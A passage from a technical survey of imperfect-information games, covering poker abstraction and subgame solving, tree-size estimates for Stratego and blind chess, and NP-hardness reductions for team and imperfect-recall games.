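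Choosing which bets to keep is circular, because you can't know which bets matter until you have solved the game. In *Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games*, Brown and Sandholm start with a few bets and add others while the solver runs. They treat each new bet as if it had been available from the start but never used. They then solve a small side game to find the opponent responses on the solver's earlier passes that would leave the player with the least regret for not having made the bet. If the regret is still too high, they give the earlier passes less weight. They prove that this method converges to an equilibrium of the full game even when the number of possible bets is infinite. In their experiments, it at first improved as fast as solving a game with few bet sizes, and it ended up with a better result than solving a game with many.

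### Removing dominated actions

Another way to shrink a game is to delete actions that no sensible player would take. An action is dominated if some mixture of the other actions at the same information set does better whatever the opponent does. Game theorists have long removed dominated strategies from games in table form, but removing a strategy may not shrink a game tree, because other strategies can still use all of the removed strategy's actions.

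*Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) gives a polynomial-time test for whether a single action is dominated. The test looks for the mixture with the largest guaranteed gain over that action. Checking the gain against each of the opponent's pure strategies could take exponentially many steps, but linear programming duality, as in the sequence form, replaces these checks with a short list of inequalities. After dominated actions are deleted, any equilibrium of the reduced game is also an equilibrium of the original game, with the deleted actions given probability 0.

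The test works only where the player has no later decision, which excludes most of no-limit hold'em. But it covers a version on some poker sites in which the first player goes all in or folds and the second calls or folds. With stacks of 8 big blinds, the test determines the play for 85 of the 169 kinds of starting hand for the first player and 96 for the second.

Removing one player's dominated actions can make some of the other player's actions dominated. With stacks of 5 big blinds, the first round of tests shows that the second player should call with any hand that contains an ace or a king. Going all in with a nine and a two of different suits then becomes dominated for the first player. After four rounds, 45 and 40 hands remain undecided for the two players. With stacks of 3 big blinds, only 2 and 1 remain.

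A cruder test, which compares the worst result of one action with the best result of another, removes nothing here. For example, it doesn't rule out folding two aces, because folding always loses just the small blind, while going all in sometimes loses the whole stack.

The all-in-or-fold game is small enough for a linear program to solve without the deletions. Ganzfried expects the savings to matter more with three or more players, and cites a three-player game that an algorithm solved in under 3 seconds with the deletions but could not solve in 24 hours without them.

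### Searching part of the game

Chess programs look ahead from the position on the board and ignore the rest of the game. Poker programs cannot do this directly, for the same reason that nobody can solve Binmore's game one branch at a time. The smallest part of the game that a program can examine separately is a subgame, which contains every history that either player might think possible and everything that can follow. In hold'em, a subgame contains every pair of hands consistent with the public cards and bets.

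Kuhn poker shows why solving even a whole subgame by itself is not enough. Suppose Bob holds the queen, faces a bet, and assumes that Ann bets kings three times as often as jacks, as in Kuhn's solution. Calling and folding both lose $1 on average, so a solver that looks only at this subgame may have him always fold. Ann could then bet every jack and lose 50 cents on average with it instead of $1.

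The usual remedy is to give Ann a choice at the start of the subgame. After seeing her card, she can either take what the card is worth in the original solution (−$1 for the jack and $7/6 for the king) or play on. If Bob calls with the queen less than a third of the time, Ann does better than −$1 by playing on with the jack. If he calls more than a third of the time, she does better than $7/6 by playing on with the king. Bob therefore has to call exactly a third of the time to do as well as he does in the original solution.

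Programs for no-limit hold'em start with a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and then solve the current subgame in more detail during play. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) describes this subgame solving as the main factor in reaching superhuman play. Assuming that the opponent has followed the blueprint often works well, but it can produce a strategy worse than the blueprint. The 2026 paper gets similar gains without that risk by choosing particular equilibria of a modified subgame that gives the opponent an extra choice.

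Solving a subgame during play also lets the program include the opponent's actual bet instead of rounding it to a preset size. To save time, many programs look only a limited number of moves ahead and estimate the values beyond that. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) reports about 50 milliseconds per pass after the flop on one desktop machine, which allows hundreds of passes in a few seconds.

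### How well programs play

The first programs to beat top professionals at heads-up no-limit hold'em appeared around 2017. One of them, Libratus, used more than 15 million core-hours, about twice as many as it took to solve limit hold'em.

In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) describe a newer program that plays the 2010 competition game and is sold by their company, GTO Wizard. It combines self-play training with solving during play. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the 2018 competition champion, by 194 mbb/g over 150,000 hands, nearly four times the win rate strong professionals aim for.

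The company also tested general-purpose language models, which received the rules and the history of each hand as text. The best model in March 2026, GPT-5.3, lost 160 mbb/g to the program. GPT-4 had lost 1,362, more than the 646 a player loses by always folding. GPT-5.3 misread about 2 percent of its own hands, mostly by confusing cards of the same suit with cards of different suits. It also mixed its actions too little, so some of its raises revealed that it held one of the very best hands.

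Two months later, *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) cut these losses by about 50 to 60 percent without search or training. Its software labels each situation and gives the language model only the relevant advice from a library written by expert players, along with a short list of reasonable actions. With this help, GPT-5.5's loss to GTO Wizard's program fell from 132 mbb/g to 57, a smaller loss than Slumbot's.

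These results do not measure exploitability. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even against an equilibrium player and loses every time to an opponent who notices. Provost and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark has the same limitation, because their program does not adapt to its opponents. The program would not punish a language model that chose reasonable actions with the wrong frequencies.

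Nobody has solved any of the three competition games the way Bowling and colleagues solved limit hold'em. Provost and colleagues describe their program's exploitability as close to zero, but they claim only to approximate an equilibrium and give no measured bound for the full game. Researchers do measure exploitability in parts of a game. *Abstraction Agent* (2026), for example, uses a language model to group hands by strategic features. In two subgames that begin at the turn, this reduces exploitability by up to 62 percent compared with grouping by expected strength.

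Exact solutions exist for heavily restricted versions such as all-in-or-fold. In 2013 Johanson proposed a game of intermediate size, with a deck of 20 cards, two betting rounds and stacks of $20. It has 155 million information sets after merging suits, and solving it would take about 7 gigabytes of memory. Researchers could use it to measure how much a player loses by grouping bets, since a computer can find the best reply in the same game with bets ungrouped.

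## Stratego and blind chess: games with hidden moves

In hold'em, all the hidden information comes from the deal, and every bet is public. A player has one of 1,326 possible hands and never has to consider more than 1,225 hands for the opponent. In other games, the players create the hidden information by placing pieces in secret or making moves the opponent can't see. An information set can then contain an enormous number of histories from the start, or grow with every move. A player may also not know what the opponent has found out.

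### Forty pieces placed in secret

In Stratego, a board game from the 1940s, each player arranges 40 pieces on the four nearest rows of a 10 by 10 board, with their ranks hidden from the opponent. The players then take turns moving one piece, and each sees where the other's piece moves but not what kind of piece it is. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both and remove the weaker one, or both if they are equal. Capturing the enemy's Flag wins the game.

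A sample setup in Schadd (2011), *Selective Search in Games of Different Complexity*, shows what each army contains: eight Scouts, six Bombs, five Miners, four each of Captains, Lieutenants and Sergeants, three Majors, two Colonels, and one each of Marshal, General, Spy and Flag. If all 40 pieces were different, there would be 40! ≈ 8.2 × 10⁴⁷ ways to place them. Swapping two Bombs changes nothing, so the number of setups is

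40! / (8! × 6! × 5! × 4! × 4! × 4! × 3! × 2!) ≈ 1.4 × 10³³.

Stratego has about 2 × 10⁶⁶ possible pairs of setups, one setup for each player. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) gives 10⁶⁶ as the number of setups for each player, but that is the number of pairs.

When the first player in Stratego makes the first move, their information set contains 1.4 × 10³³ histories, about 10³⁰ times as many as in hold'em. Players also choose their setups, whereas poker hands are dealt, so a strategy has to include a probability for each of the roughly 10³³ setups.

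After the setup, the hidden information in Stratego can only shrink, because all later moves are public. Bombs and the Flag cannot move, so when a player first moves a piece, the opponent can rule out 7/40 of the setups. Only Scouts can move more than one square, so if that first move is longer, the opponent can rule out four fifths. If the first battle reveals the Marshal, only 1/40 of the setups remain possible. As in Battleship, the product rule therefore gives only an upper bound on the number of information sets.

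### Estimating a tree from a sample of games

Johanson could count no-limit hold'em exactly because the legal bets depend on very few facts about a hand. Stratego has no such shortcut, so researchers estimate the size of its tree, usually with a method that Claude Shannon applied to chess in 1950. If players have b legal moves on average and a game lasts p plies (single moves by one player), the tree has roughly bᵖ endings.

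Schadd's estimate, which he credits to a 2010 thesis by Arts, uses a database of 4,500 games between people. The games averaged 318 plies and 22 legal moves per ply. Schadd treats the 30 captures of unknown pieces in an average game as chance events with about 7 possible outcomes each. This gives 22³¹⁸ × 7³⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁵².

People usually quote 10⁵³⁵ for the size of Stratego's game tree. Perolat and colleagues give this figure alongside 10³⁶⁰ for Go and 10¹⁶⁴ for no-limit hold'em. A longer average game would explain why it is higher than the 10⁴⁵² that Schadd's formula gives for 318 plies. The same formula gives 10⁵³⁵ for 380 plies, and Popular Science's *Here’s how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego* puts the average at more than 380 moves.

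The estimate also depends on how hidden pieces are treated. Stratego has no chance moves, so if a history begins with both setups, the setups and moves determine the result of every capture. Multiplying the 2 × 10⁶⁶ pairs of setups by 22³¹⁸ gives about 10⁴⁹³ histories instead of 10⁴⁵². Schadd puts the number of positions at no more than 10¹¹⁵, which is much smaller because many histories lead to the same position.

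Raising b to the average length of a game also introduces an error. In the betting in Kuhn poker, for example, every decision has two options. If both players choose at random, three quarters of hands end after two actions and the rest after three, for an average of 2.25. Shannon's method gives 2²·²⁵ ≈ 4.8 endings, but there are 5.

An exact method for counting a game's endings is to play games at random, multiply the numbers of options along each one, and average the products. A random game reaches each ending with probability 1 divided by that ending's product, so each ending adds exactly 1 to the expected average. For the betting in Kuhn poker, this gives ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 8 = 5 endings.

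The error in Shannon's method is tiny in Kuhn poker but can be huge in a long game. For example, if a game always offers 35 moves and a randomly played game is equally likely to last 100 or 200 plies, the method uses the average length of 150 and gives about 10²³², while the true number of endings is above 10³⁰⁸. Multiplying the move counts within each sampled game and averaging the products would correct this in principle, but nearly all of the total comes from the longest games. If those are rare, a sample of 10,000 games may include none of them.

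### Reconnaissance blind chess

In reconnaissance blind chess, players see their own pieces but not their opponent's. Before each move, a player chooses a 3 by 3 area of the board, and an arbiter privately tells them what is there. The arbiter also tells players where their own piece ended up, whether it captured anything, and whether they lost a piece. Players may pass, and they win by capturing the king.

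*On the Complexity of Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (Markowitz, Gardner and Llorens, 2019) estimates the size of reconnaissance blind chess from tournaments between simple programs, with 50 games per pairing. The main estimate comes from a program that lists every position the opponent may have and looks wherever it expects to shorten the list the most. For each game this program played against itself, the paper multiplies the numbers of information sets that each look and each move could lead to. It averages these products over all the games and compares the average with figures for other games.

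| Game | Size | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Limit hold'em | 10¹³ | Information sets after merging suits |
| Chess | 10⁴³ | Positions |
| Reconnaissance blind chess | 10¹³⁹ | Information sets |
| No-limit hold'em (2010 competition game) | 10¹⁶² | Information sets |
| Go | 10¹⁷⁰ | Positions |

The rows are not fully comparable because an information set in blind chess includes everything the player has seen and done. Different orders of play therefore count separately, while a position in chess or Go counts once regardless of the order of moves that led to it.

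The estimate also depends on which program is playing. When the list-keeping program plays itself, each turn leads to an average of 7,619 possible information sets, and 36 turns at that rate give about 10¹⁴⁰. A program that guesses where its opponent will move averages 3,448 against itself, which would give 10¹²⁷ over the same number of turns. A program that looks and moves at random averages 160,428, which would give 10¹⁸⁷, but Markowitz and colleagues could follow it for only six turns before their computer ran out of memory.

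They also measured how much is hidden at a single decision, which is less in blind chess than in hold'em. Before looking, the list-keeping program had an average of 181 possible positions on its list, compared with 1,083 possible hands for the opponent in hold'em. The hold'em figure weights the four betting rounds equally; averaged over information sets, it is 990.

The comparison changes if one counts histories. On each turn the opponent looks at one of 36 areas of the board, and the player never learns which. After seven turns there are 36⁷ ≈ 7.8 × 10¹⁰ possible sequences of these choices, even if the player knows where every piece is. Counting them raises the average from 181 to 1.3 × 10⁶⁸. That average comes almost entirely from the last turns of the longest games, since the number of sequences doesn't pass 10⁶⁵ until the 43rd turn.

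These extra histories matter because the opponent's next move depends on what the opponent knows. A player will never try to sneak up on the king if they assume the opponent sees everything, and will take foolish risks if they assume the opponent sees nothing. In hold'em, however, both players know exactly which cards each of them has seen, so the number of possible hands equals the number of possible histories.

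Markowitz and colleagues see two further obstacles to using poker methods in blind chess. Poker programs can group similar bets, but chess moves are harder to group because moving a rook by one square can completely change the position. Poker programs also rely on solving subgames, but a subgame in blind chess could include most of the game because neither player knows what the other has learned.

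### Dark Chinese chess

In dark Chinese chess, or JieQi, each side's 15 pieces other than the king are shuffled and placed face down on the usual starting squares. A face-down piece makes its first move as if it were the piece that normally starts on its square. The player then turns it over, and it moves as its true type from then on.

Wang and Lu (2021), in *On the Complexity of Dark Chinese Chess*, simulated 10,000 games of random legal moves. The games averaged 133 plies, with about 34 legal moves per ply. The paper gives a tree size of 10²⁰⁵ using a branching factor of 35, but a factor of 34 gives a result about 50 times smaller. The estimate also leaves out the chance outcomes when pieces are turned over, and random play may produce games very unlike those of people trying to win.

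At the start, the information set has about 10¹⁷ members. Each side has five soldiers and five pairs of other pieces, which can be shuffled in 15! / (5! × 2⁵) ≈ 3.4 × 10⁸ ways, so there are 1.2 × 10¹⁷ arrangements for the two sides together. The average size over the random games was 10¹⁵. Wang and Lu also count 10⁵⁷ information sets, but this is the number of different views of the board, which ignores the order of play.

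The figure of 10¹⁷ makes the game look harder than it is, because at the start neither player knows what any face-down piece is. Shuffling the pieces before play has the same effect as letting chance decide what a piece is when a player turns it over. If the tree puts the chance moves there, every information set contains a single history, as in backgammon, until a player captures a face-down piece. The capturing player sees what the piece is but its owner does not, and this is the only source of private information. Since there are six kinds of piece, three face-down pieces that a player has lost can have at most 6³ = 216 combinations of identities, counting order.

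The size of an information set therefore depends partly on how one draws the game tree. Private information is what one player has seen and another has not, so 10¹⁷ arrangements that nobody has seen contain no private information.

### Fog of War chess

In Fog of War chess, also called dark chess, players see only the squares to which their pieces can legally move. There is no check, and capturing the king wins. After White's first move, Black can see none of White's pieces, so Black's information set contains 20 histories, one for each opening move. After further hidden moves, many of the histories lead to the same position, since White may have brought out the same two knights in either order.

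Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, give a lower bound on how many positions one information set can include. Suppose that both players advance all eight pawns two squares, so that the pawns block each other, and then shuffle their other pieces behind them. Each side has 24 squares for its eight pieces. One bishop has 12 light squares to choose from and the other has 12 dark ones. The remaining pieces are a king, a queen, two rooks and two knights, which gives

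12 × 12 × (22 × 21 × 20 × 19 × 18 × 17) / 4 ≈ 2 × 10⁹

arrangements, and the opponent cannot tell them apart. Such large sets almost never occur in real games, because players try to find out where the enemy pieces are. In a sample of 1,000 games, the average number of possible positions was 17,264.

A more serious problem is the size of the common-knowledge set, which is needed to build a subgame in the usual way. The set starts with the histories that a player considers possible, then adds every history that the opponent could confuse with one of them, then every history that the player could confuse with one of those, and so on until nothing new appears. In hold'em it contains at most 1.6 million pairs of hands. In the blocked chess position it contains at least 4 × 10¹⁸ positions, because both sides' arrangements are hidden.

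These chains can link positions that look unrelated. Zhang and Sandholm show two positions, both reached after two moves by each side, that differ in which pieces White and Black have moved and where. A computer search found that the shortest chain between them has nine steps. If one of these is the real position, both players know that the other isn't, they both know that they both know this, and so on for eight levels, but not nine.

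Unlike poker, blind chess has no chance moves. If Black always plays the same way and White knows how, White can work out where all of Black's pieces are and is in effect playing ordinary chess, while Black still cannot see White's pieces. Players therefore have to randomise to keep anything hidden. For example, if Black replies to a pawn move to c4 by moving a pawn to d5, White can occasionally bring out the queen to attack the unseen king along a diagonal. Black cannot both guard against this and protect the pawn, so White gains almost a pawn on average by choosing randomly between this move and a quieter one.

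Endgames show on a small scale how the set of possible positions can grow and shrink. Stannat (2026), in *Fog of War Chess*, proves that White, with a king and queen, can always force a win against a lone black king whose starting square is known, even if White cannot see it afterwards. White first brings the king to a corner with the queen beside it. The two pieces then move along the board together, protecting each other, and confine the black king to 48 squares, then 24, then 16. A king and rook also win in ordinary chess, but in Fog of War chess they cannot guarantee a win from some starting positions, whereas a king and two rooks can guarantee one.

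With only two kings left, a player can draw most positions by randomising. If a king has two safe squares next to each other, it can choose one at random and then shuffle back and forth between them. An enemy king that comes close enough to attack is captured half the time.

### Finding a history that fits

Before a program can search ahead in any of these games, it must find histories that fit what the players have seen. In *History Filtering in Imperfect Information Games*, Solinas, Rebstock and colleagues (2023) call this task history filtering and study how hard it is when the input is only the public history and the game's rules.

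They prove that producing even one such history can be hard. In their example, player 1 secretly sets m variables to true or false. In every later round, the game announces a random clause that this assignment satisfies, such as "x₁ is true or x₄ is false or x₇ is true". A history that fits the announcements must include an assignment that satisfies all of them, so finding one means solving a satisfiability problem. The task is complete for FNP, the version of NP in which an algorithm must produce a solution, not just decide whether one exists. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can find such a history in time polynomial in the number of announcements.

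The program could instead keep a running list of the assignments that are still possible, but the list would start with 2ᵐ entries. The hardness result is about the worst case. Any satisfiable formula of this type can appear, but some are very unlikely, and the theorem does not establish how hard a typical sequence of announcements would be.

Listing all the histories that fit a public history takes polynomial time exactly when, for every public history, the number that fit is at most a polynomial in its length. Solinas and colleagues call such games sparse. Hold'em is sparse, and it stays sparse with a deck of n cards if each player still gets two. If each player gets k cards, the number of deals grows exponentially in k, and the game is no longer sparse. Sparse games can still be too big in practice. Hearts has a fixed deck, so the number of deals is at most a constant, but that constant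 is too large for any computer to list them all.

In trick-taking games, it is easy to find one deal consistent with the play, even when it is hard to list them all. Players must follow suit if they can, so a player who doesn't has no cards left in that suit. Suppose Ann and Bob have three unseen cards each, and the six cards are three spades, one heart and two clubs. If Ann has no clubs and Bob has no hearts, Bob must have both clubs and one spade, and Ann must have the heart and two spades. Only 3 of the 20 ways to divide the cards remain. With more players, a standard maximum-flow algorithm finds a valid split by sending the cards of each suit through a network to players who may still hold that suit.

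A program must also sample deals in the right proportions, because the players' choices make some deals much more likely than others. Solinas and colleagues start with one valid deal and repeatedly swap a few cards between hands, accepting or rejecting each swap so that, in the long run, each deal appears in proportion to its probability. In a small version of the game Oh Hell with 544,320 possible deals, 400 samples, each taken after 20 swaps, were enough for a good estimate of a position's value. They have not proved how many swaps larger games need. With a full deck, more than 10⁶¹ histories can be consistent with one public history.

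In Stratego, as in the trick-taking games, it is easy to find a setup that fits the observed play but hard to judge which of the possible setups a sensible opponent would have chosen. A setup fits if it has movable pieces on the squares whose pieces have moved, with the rest placed anywhere.

### How the strongest programs cope

In 2022, Perolat and colleagues considered it intractable to search ahead in Stratego. Their program, DeepNash, chose its moves with a neural network trained by playing against itself. It won 42 of 50 ranked games on a website for human players and reached third place there.

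*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that uses search. A second neural network, trained on the program's own games, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. At each move, the program uses these predictions to draw likely arrangements, plays out the possible moves for up to 40 plies, and averages neural-network estimates of the resulting positions. It then raises the probabilities of the better moves by a limited amount and draws a move from the new distribution. Always choosing the move with the best average would remove the randomness a player needs when information is hidden.

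The amount of computation depends on the number of samples rather than the size of the information set. Ataraxos played out 1,000 continuations per move, which took about 1.3 seconds. Its training cost a few thousand dollars, about 1/500 as much as DeepNash's. In a 20-game match, it beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws, even though only Niemeijer could adapt to his opponent.

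In Fog of War chess, Zhang and Sandholm's program Obscuro keeps a list of every possible position but examines only a few hundred of them. It builds a game tree from positions in its last search, adding others at random if needed to reach 256. The tree includes positions that could be on the board and positions that the opponent could confuse with them, but leaves out positions linked to these only by longer chains of confusion. The program then alternates between solving the tree with a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation and adding new moves to it. Stockfish, an ordinary chess program, scores the positions at the edge of the tree as if both players could see the whole board.

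Obscuro ran on a desktop computer and beat the top-ranked human player in 16 of 20 games. It randomises among at most three moves, and only when its calculations suggest that this is safe. With these restrictions, it scored 70 percent against a version without them.

Leaving out the longer chains comes with no general guarantee. Zhang and Sandholm cite an example from their earlier work in which a similar shortcut makes a strategy worse than before the search. Keeping a complete list of positions works only because the lists are usually short. Stratego, with 10³³ setups to consider at the start, would need a different method, such as the sampling that Ataraxos uses.

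## Two small games that encode NP-hard problems

Stratego and Fog of War chess are hard because of their size, but a game whose tree fits on a sheet of paper can belong to a family that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Researchers show that a family is hard by reducing a known NP-hard problem to it. One family, built from logical formulas, is hard because two partners cannot share what they see. Another, built from lists of numbers, is hard only for a player who does not randomise.

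### A formula for two partners

The formula in a satisfiability problem is usually a list of clauses, such as "x or y or not z". Each part of a clause is a literal, which is a variable or its negation. An assignment of true or false to each variable satisfies a clause if it makes at least one of the clause's literals true, and it satisfies the formula if it satisfies every clause.

The game comes from *Extensive-form correlated equilibrium* (von Stengel and Forges, 2008). Ann and Carol are partners with no opponent except chance. Chance picks one of the n clauses uniformly at random. Ann sees the clause and picks one of its literals. Carol sees only the variable in that literal, not the clause or whether the literal is negated. She then sets the variable to true or false. The partners win 1 if Carol's choice makes Ann's literal true, and 0 otherwise.

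Carol's strategy gives each variable a truth value, so it is an assignment. Ann's best plan is to pick a true literal whenever her clause contains one. The partners then win exactly when chance picks a clause that Carol's assignment satisfies, so the value of the game is the largest share of the clauses that any assignment can satisfy. If the formula is satisfiable, the value is 1. If not, every assignment leaves at least one clause unsatisfied, and chance picks that clause with probability 1/n, so the value is at most 1 − 1/n.

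One example is the formula with all eight clauses on x, y and z, one for each pattern of signs, from "x or y or z" to "not x or not y or not z". Every assignment fails exactly one clause. For example, setting all three variables to false fails only "x or y or z". The formula is therefore unsatisfiable, and the game's value is 7/8. Removing any one clause would raise the value to 1.

The tree has 81 histories: the root, 8 clauses, 24 choices of literal and 48 endings. Of its 11 information sets, Ann has 8 with one history each, and Carol has 3 with eight histories each. Ann has 3⁸ = 6,561 pure strategies and Carol has 2³ = 8, so the team has 52,488 joint pure strategies, of which 576 achieve 7/8.

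For a formula with n clauses of three literals each, the tree has 10n + 1 histories. A formula with 1,000 variables and 4,000 clauses has about 10³⁰¹ possible assignments, but its tree has only 40,001 histories, which a computer can write out almost instantly. If a program could solve every game of this kind in time polynomial in the size of the tree, it could test any such formula in polynomial time by solving its game and checking whether the value is 1. The program would not need extreme precision, because the value for an unsatisfiable formula is at least 1/n lower. Since satisfiability is NP-complete for these formulas, P would then equal NP.

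The difficulty disappears if Carol knows what Ann knows, because Carol can then make true whichever literal Ann picks. The partners always win, even when the formula is unsatisfiable. Hiding the clause forces Carol to give x the same value in every clause that contains it. Li and colleagues point out that the same trick gives multi-prover interactive proofs their power, where a checker questions two provers separately so that neither can adapt to the other's answers.

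Randomising does not help Ann and Carol. They face only chance, so the payoff of a mixed strategy is an average over pure strategies, and at least one of those does as well as the average. The problem is therefore just as hard if they may randomise.

Approximating the value is also hard. When every clause has three different variables, a random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so the value is never below 7/8. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that it is NP-hard to tell formulas with value 1 from formulas whose value is barely above 7/8, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always estimate the value to within 0.06.

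### A sum that Ann has to hit

The subset-sum problem is to decide, given a list of whole numbers and a target k, whether some of the numbers add up to exactly k. It is NP-complete. Li and colleagues turn it into a game between two opponents.

In this example, the numbers are 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 9. Chance draws one of the three numbers, and Ann sees it and either takes it or leaves it. Bob sees neither the number nor Ann's choice, and says "too low" or "too high". Ann's payoffs are as follows.

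| Number drawn | Ann's choice | Bob says "too low" | Bob says "too high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Take | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | Take | 15 | 3 |
| 7 | Take | 21 | −3 |
| Any | Leave | 0 | 18 |

With n numbers, taking the number j gives a payoff of n × j against "too low" and 2k − n × j against "too high". Leaving it gives 0 and 2k, respectively.

Ann's pure strategies are the eight sets of numbers she might take. If the numbers in her set add up to s, she wins s on average when Bob says "too low" and 18 − s when he says "too high". Bob's better answer gives her the smaller of the two, so she can guarantee 9 only if s is 9. The possible sums are 0, 3, 5, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 15. The closest to 9 are 8 (from 3 and 5) and 10 (from 3 and 7), and each guarantees 8. For any list of whole numbers, the pure maxmin value is k if some set adds up to the target k, and at most k − 1 if none does. A fast way to find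 this value would therefore solve subset sum.

Ann can do better by tossing a biased coin. If she has a 0.6 probability of taking whatever number chance draws, the expected sum is 0.6 × 15 = 9, and she wins 9 on average whatever Bob says. She cannot guarantee more, because Bob can choose by tossing a fair coin, which gives her an average of 9 in every row of the table. For any list whose total is at least k, Ann's best randomised strategy is to take each number with probability k divided by the total. Computing this requires only a sum and a division, whereas finding the best pure strategy is NP-hard.

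The hardness therefore comes entirely from forbidding randomness. Ann has perfect information here, since each of her three information sets contains one history, and Bob makes a single decision. Li and colleagues list practical reasons for forbidding randomness. For example, an attacker who watches a security agency can predict its patrols if it seldom changes its plan, and people who carry out a protocol may find it hard to learn several and switch between them.

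This reduction also depends on long numbers. A program can solve subset sum by listing every reachable total up to k, which takes about n × k steps. That is quick when k is 9 but impractical when k has 60 digits, even though a 60-digit number fits on one line of input. Rounding the numbers first gives a fast method that always guarantees Ann a result within 1 percent of the list's total from the best she can guarantee, so this game, unlike the satisfiability game, is easy to solve approximately.

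### What chance, hidden moves and partners each add

Li and colleagues determine how hard it is to find the best pure guarantee in an explicit game tree for every combination of three features: how much Ann's side knows, how much Bob's side knows, and whether the game has chance nodes. A side may see everything, have perfect recall but not see every move, or be a team whose members each have perfect recall but know different things.

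| Ann's side | No chance, any opponent | Chance, Bob sees everything | Chance, Bob has perfect recall | Chance, Bob's side is a team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees everything | P | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Perfect recall | P | NP-complete | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Team | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

If both sides see everything, a program can work backwards from the endings, with or without chance. Hidden moves alone do not make the problem hard. In a game without chance, a pure strategy makes Ann predictable, so Bob can work out before the game which path each of his plans would produce. He can plan the moves he would make if he saw everything, and so reach the same ending blind. His information therefore makes no difference, and neither does splitting his side into partners, who can agree on the path beforehand.

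Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance*, use this fact to find Ann's best pure strategy in time linear in the size of the tree when she has perfect recall. They first let Bob see everything. Working up from the endings, they give each of Bob's nodes the smallest value among its branches. At each of Ann's information sets, they find the smallest value of each action over all the histories in the set and keep the action for which this value is largest. Using the smallest value is correct because Ann has made the same moves on the way to every history in the set, so Bob's moves alone determine which one is reached, and he can choose the worst one for her.

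This argument fails when the game includes chance, as the subset-sum game shows. Neither player sees the other's choice, so Bob could speak before chance draws the number without changing the game. Each of Ann's information sets would then contain two histories, one for each thing Bob may have said. For each number, the rule takes the worse of the two, which gives 9 for taking the 3, 3 for taking the 5 and 0 for leaving the 7, or 4 on average. But Bob has to say the same thing for all three numbers, so Ann can guarantee 8. The rule's error is strategy fusion, because it lets Bob choose separately for each draw. The answer of 4 is right only if Bob hears the number and Ann's choice before he speaks.

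If Bob speaks first instead, he has perfect information and Ann has only perfect recall, so the same game proves hardness in that case too. Li and colleagues note that this also follows from a 2001 reduction by Frank and Basin from the clique problem, which involves no long numbers and asks whether a network contains a group of a given size whose members are all linked. Blair, Mutchler and van Lent had shown in 1996 that the game problem is NP-hard when both players have perfect recall. The version of the subset-sum game in which Ann sees everything strengthens their result.

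Finding a team's best strategy is hard even without chance. Suppose that Bob, rather than chance, chooses the clause in the satisfiability game. If the formula is satisfiable, Ann and Carol can still win every time. If it is not, Bob can pick a clause that their assignment fails, so their pure guarantee drops to 0. Li and colleagues give a second example, based on three-colouring a map. Bob shows each partner a country, possibly the same one, and each partner names one of the three colours. The partners must agree if they see the same country and differ if their countries share a border. They can guarantee a win exactly when the map has a proper three-colouring.

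Randomness matters again when Bob, rather than chance, picks the clause. With all eight clauses on x, y and z, the partners can guarantee 7/8 if they draw one of the eight assignments at random before the game and both remember it, because each clause is false under only one assignment. If they must randomise separately, they can guarantee only 1/2, because Bob can always pick a clause in which each literal is true with probability at most 1/2. The partners reach 1/2 by always using x and having Carol toss a fair coin for its value.

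When the game includes chance and Bob's side is a team, the problem is no longer in NP, assuming NP ≠ Σ₂ᴾ, because finding the team's best reply is itself a problem like the satisfiability game.

Li and colleagues prove hardness using a puzzle about square tiles with coloured sides. A tiling of an m by m board is legal if touching sides match and the outer edge has one fixed colour. The puzzle is to decide whether there is a legal first row that nobody can extend to a legal tiling of the whole board. In the game, chance picks a column and Ann picks a tile for that square of the first row. Chance then shows each of Bob's two partners a random square of the board, and each names a tile without seeing Ann's tile.

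Bob's side loses 2m⁵ if both partners see the same square and name different tiles, and 2m⁴ if the first partner sees Ann's square and names a different tile from hers. These penalties are large enough that the partners do best to agree on one tiling that extends Ann's row. Ann loses heavily if her row is illegal, and she wins 1 whenever chance shows the partners a mistake elsewhere on their board. If some legal row has no legal extension, she can guarantee at least 1/m⁴, and otherwise she can guarantee no more than 0. With 5 kinds of tile and a 10 by 10 board, the game tree has 12.5 million endings, while the board has about 8 × 10⁶⁹ possible tilings.

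If players may randomise, linear programming solves every case in which both sides have perfect recall. All the NP-complete entries outside the table's last row and column are therefore hard only because players are restricted to pure strategies. The entries for teams stay hard even with randomisation.

### Players who forget

A team is formally one player with imperfect recall, and the first hardness results were stated for such players. Koller and Megiddo proved in 1992 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a player with imperfect recall can guarantee a given payoff, and that the problem with pure strategies is Σ₂ᴾ-hard if both players have imperfect recall. In *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) establish the exact complexity of the randomised versions for games in which players always know how many moves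 have been made. When both sides have imperfect recall, the problem is Δ₂ᴾ-complete with mixed strategies, where a team can agree on a random joint plan, and Σ₂ᴾ-complete with behaviour strategies.

Koller and Megiddo also found that a forgetful player's best behaviour strategy may need irrational probabilities. Hansen and colleagues give a simpler example with one player and no chance. The player goes left or right three times, never remembering whether she has moved before. Three lefts pay −2, three rights pay −1, and anything else pays 0. If she could remember her moves, she would go left, then right, and get 0.

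All seven of her decision histories lie in one information set, so a behaviour strategy is a single probability p of going left. Her expected payoff is

−2p³ − (1 − p)³,

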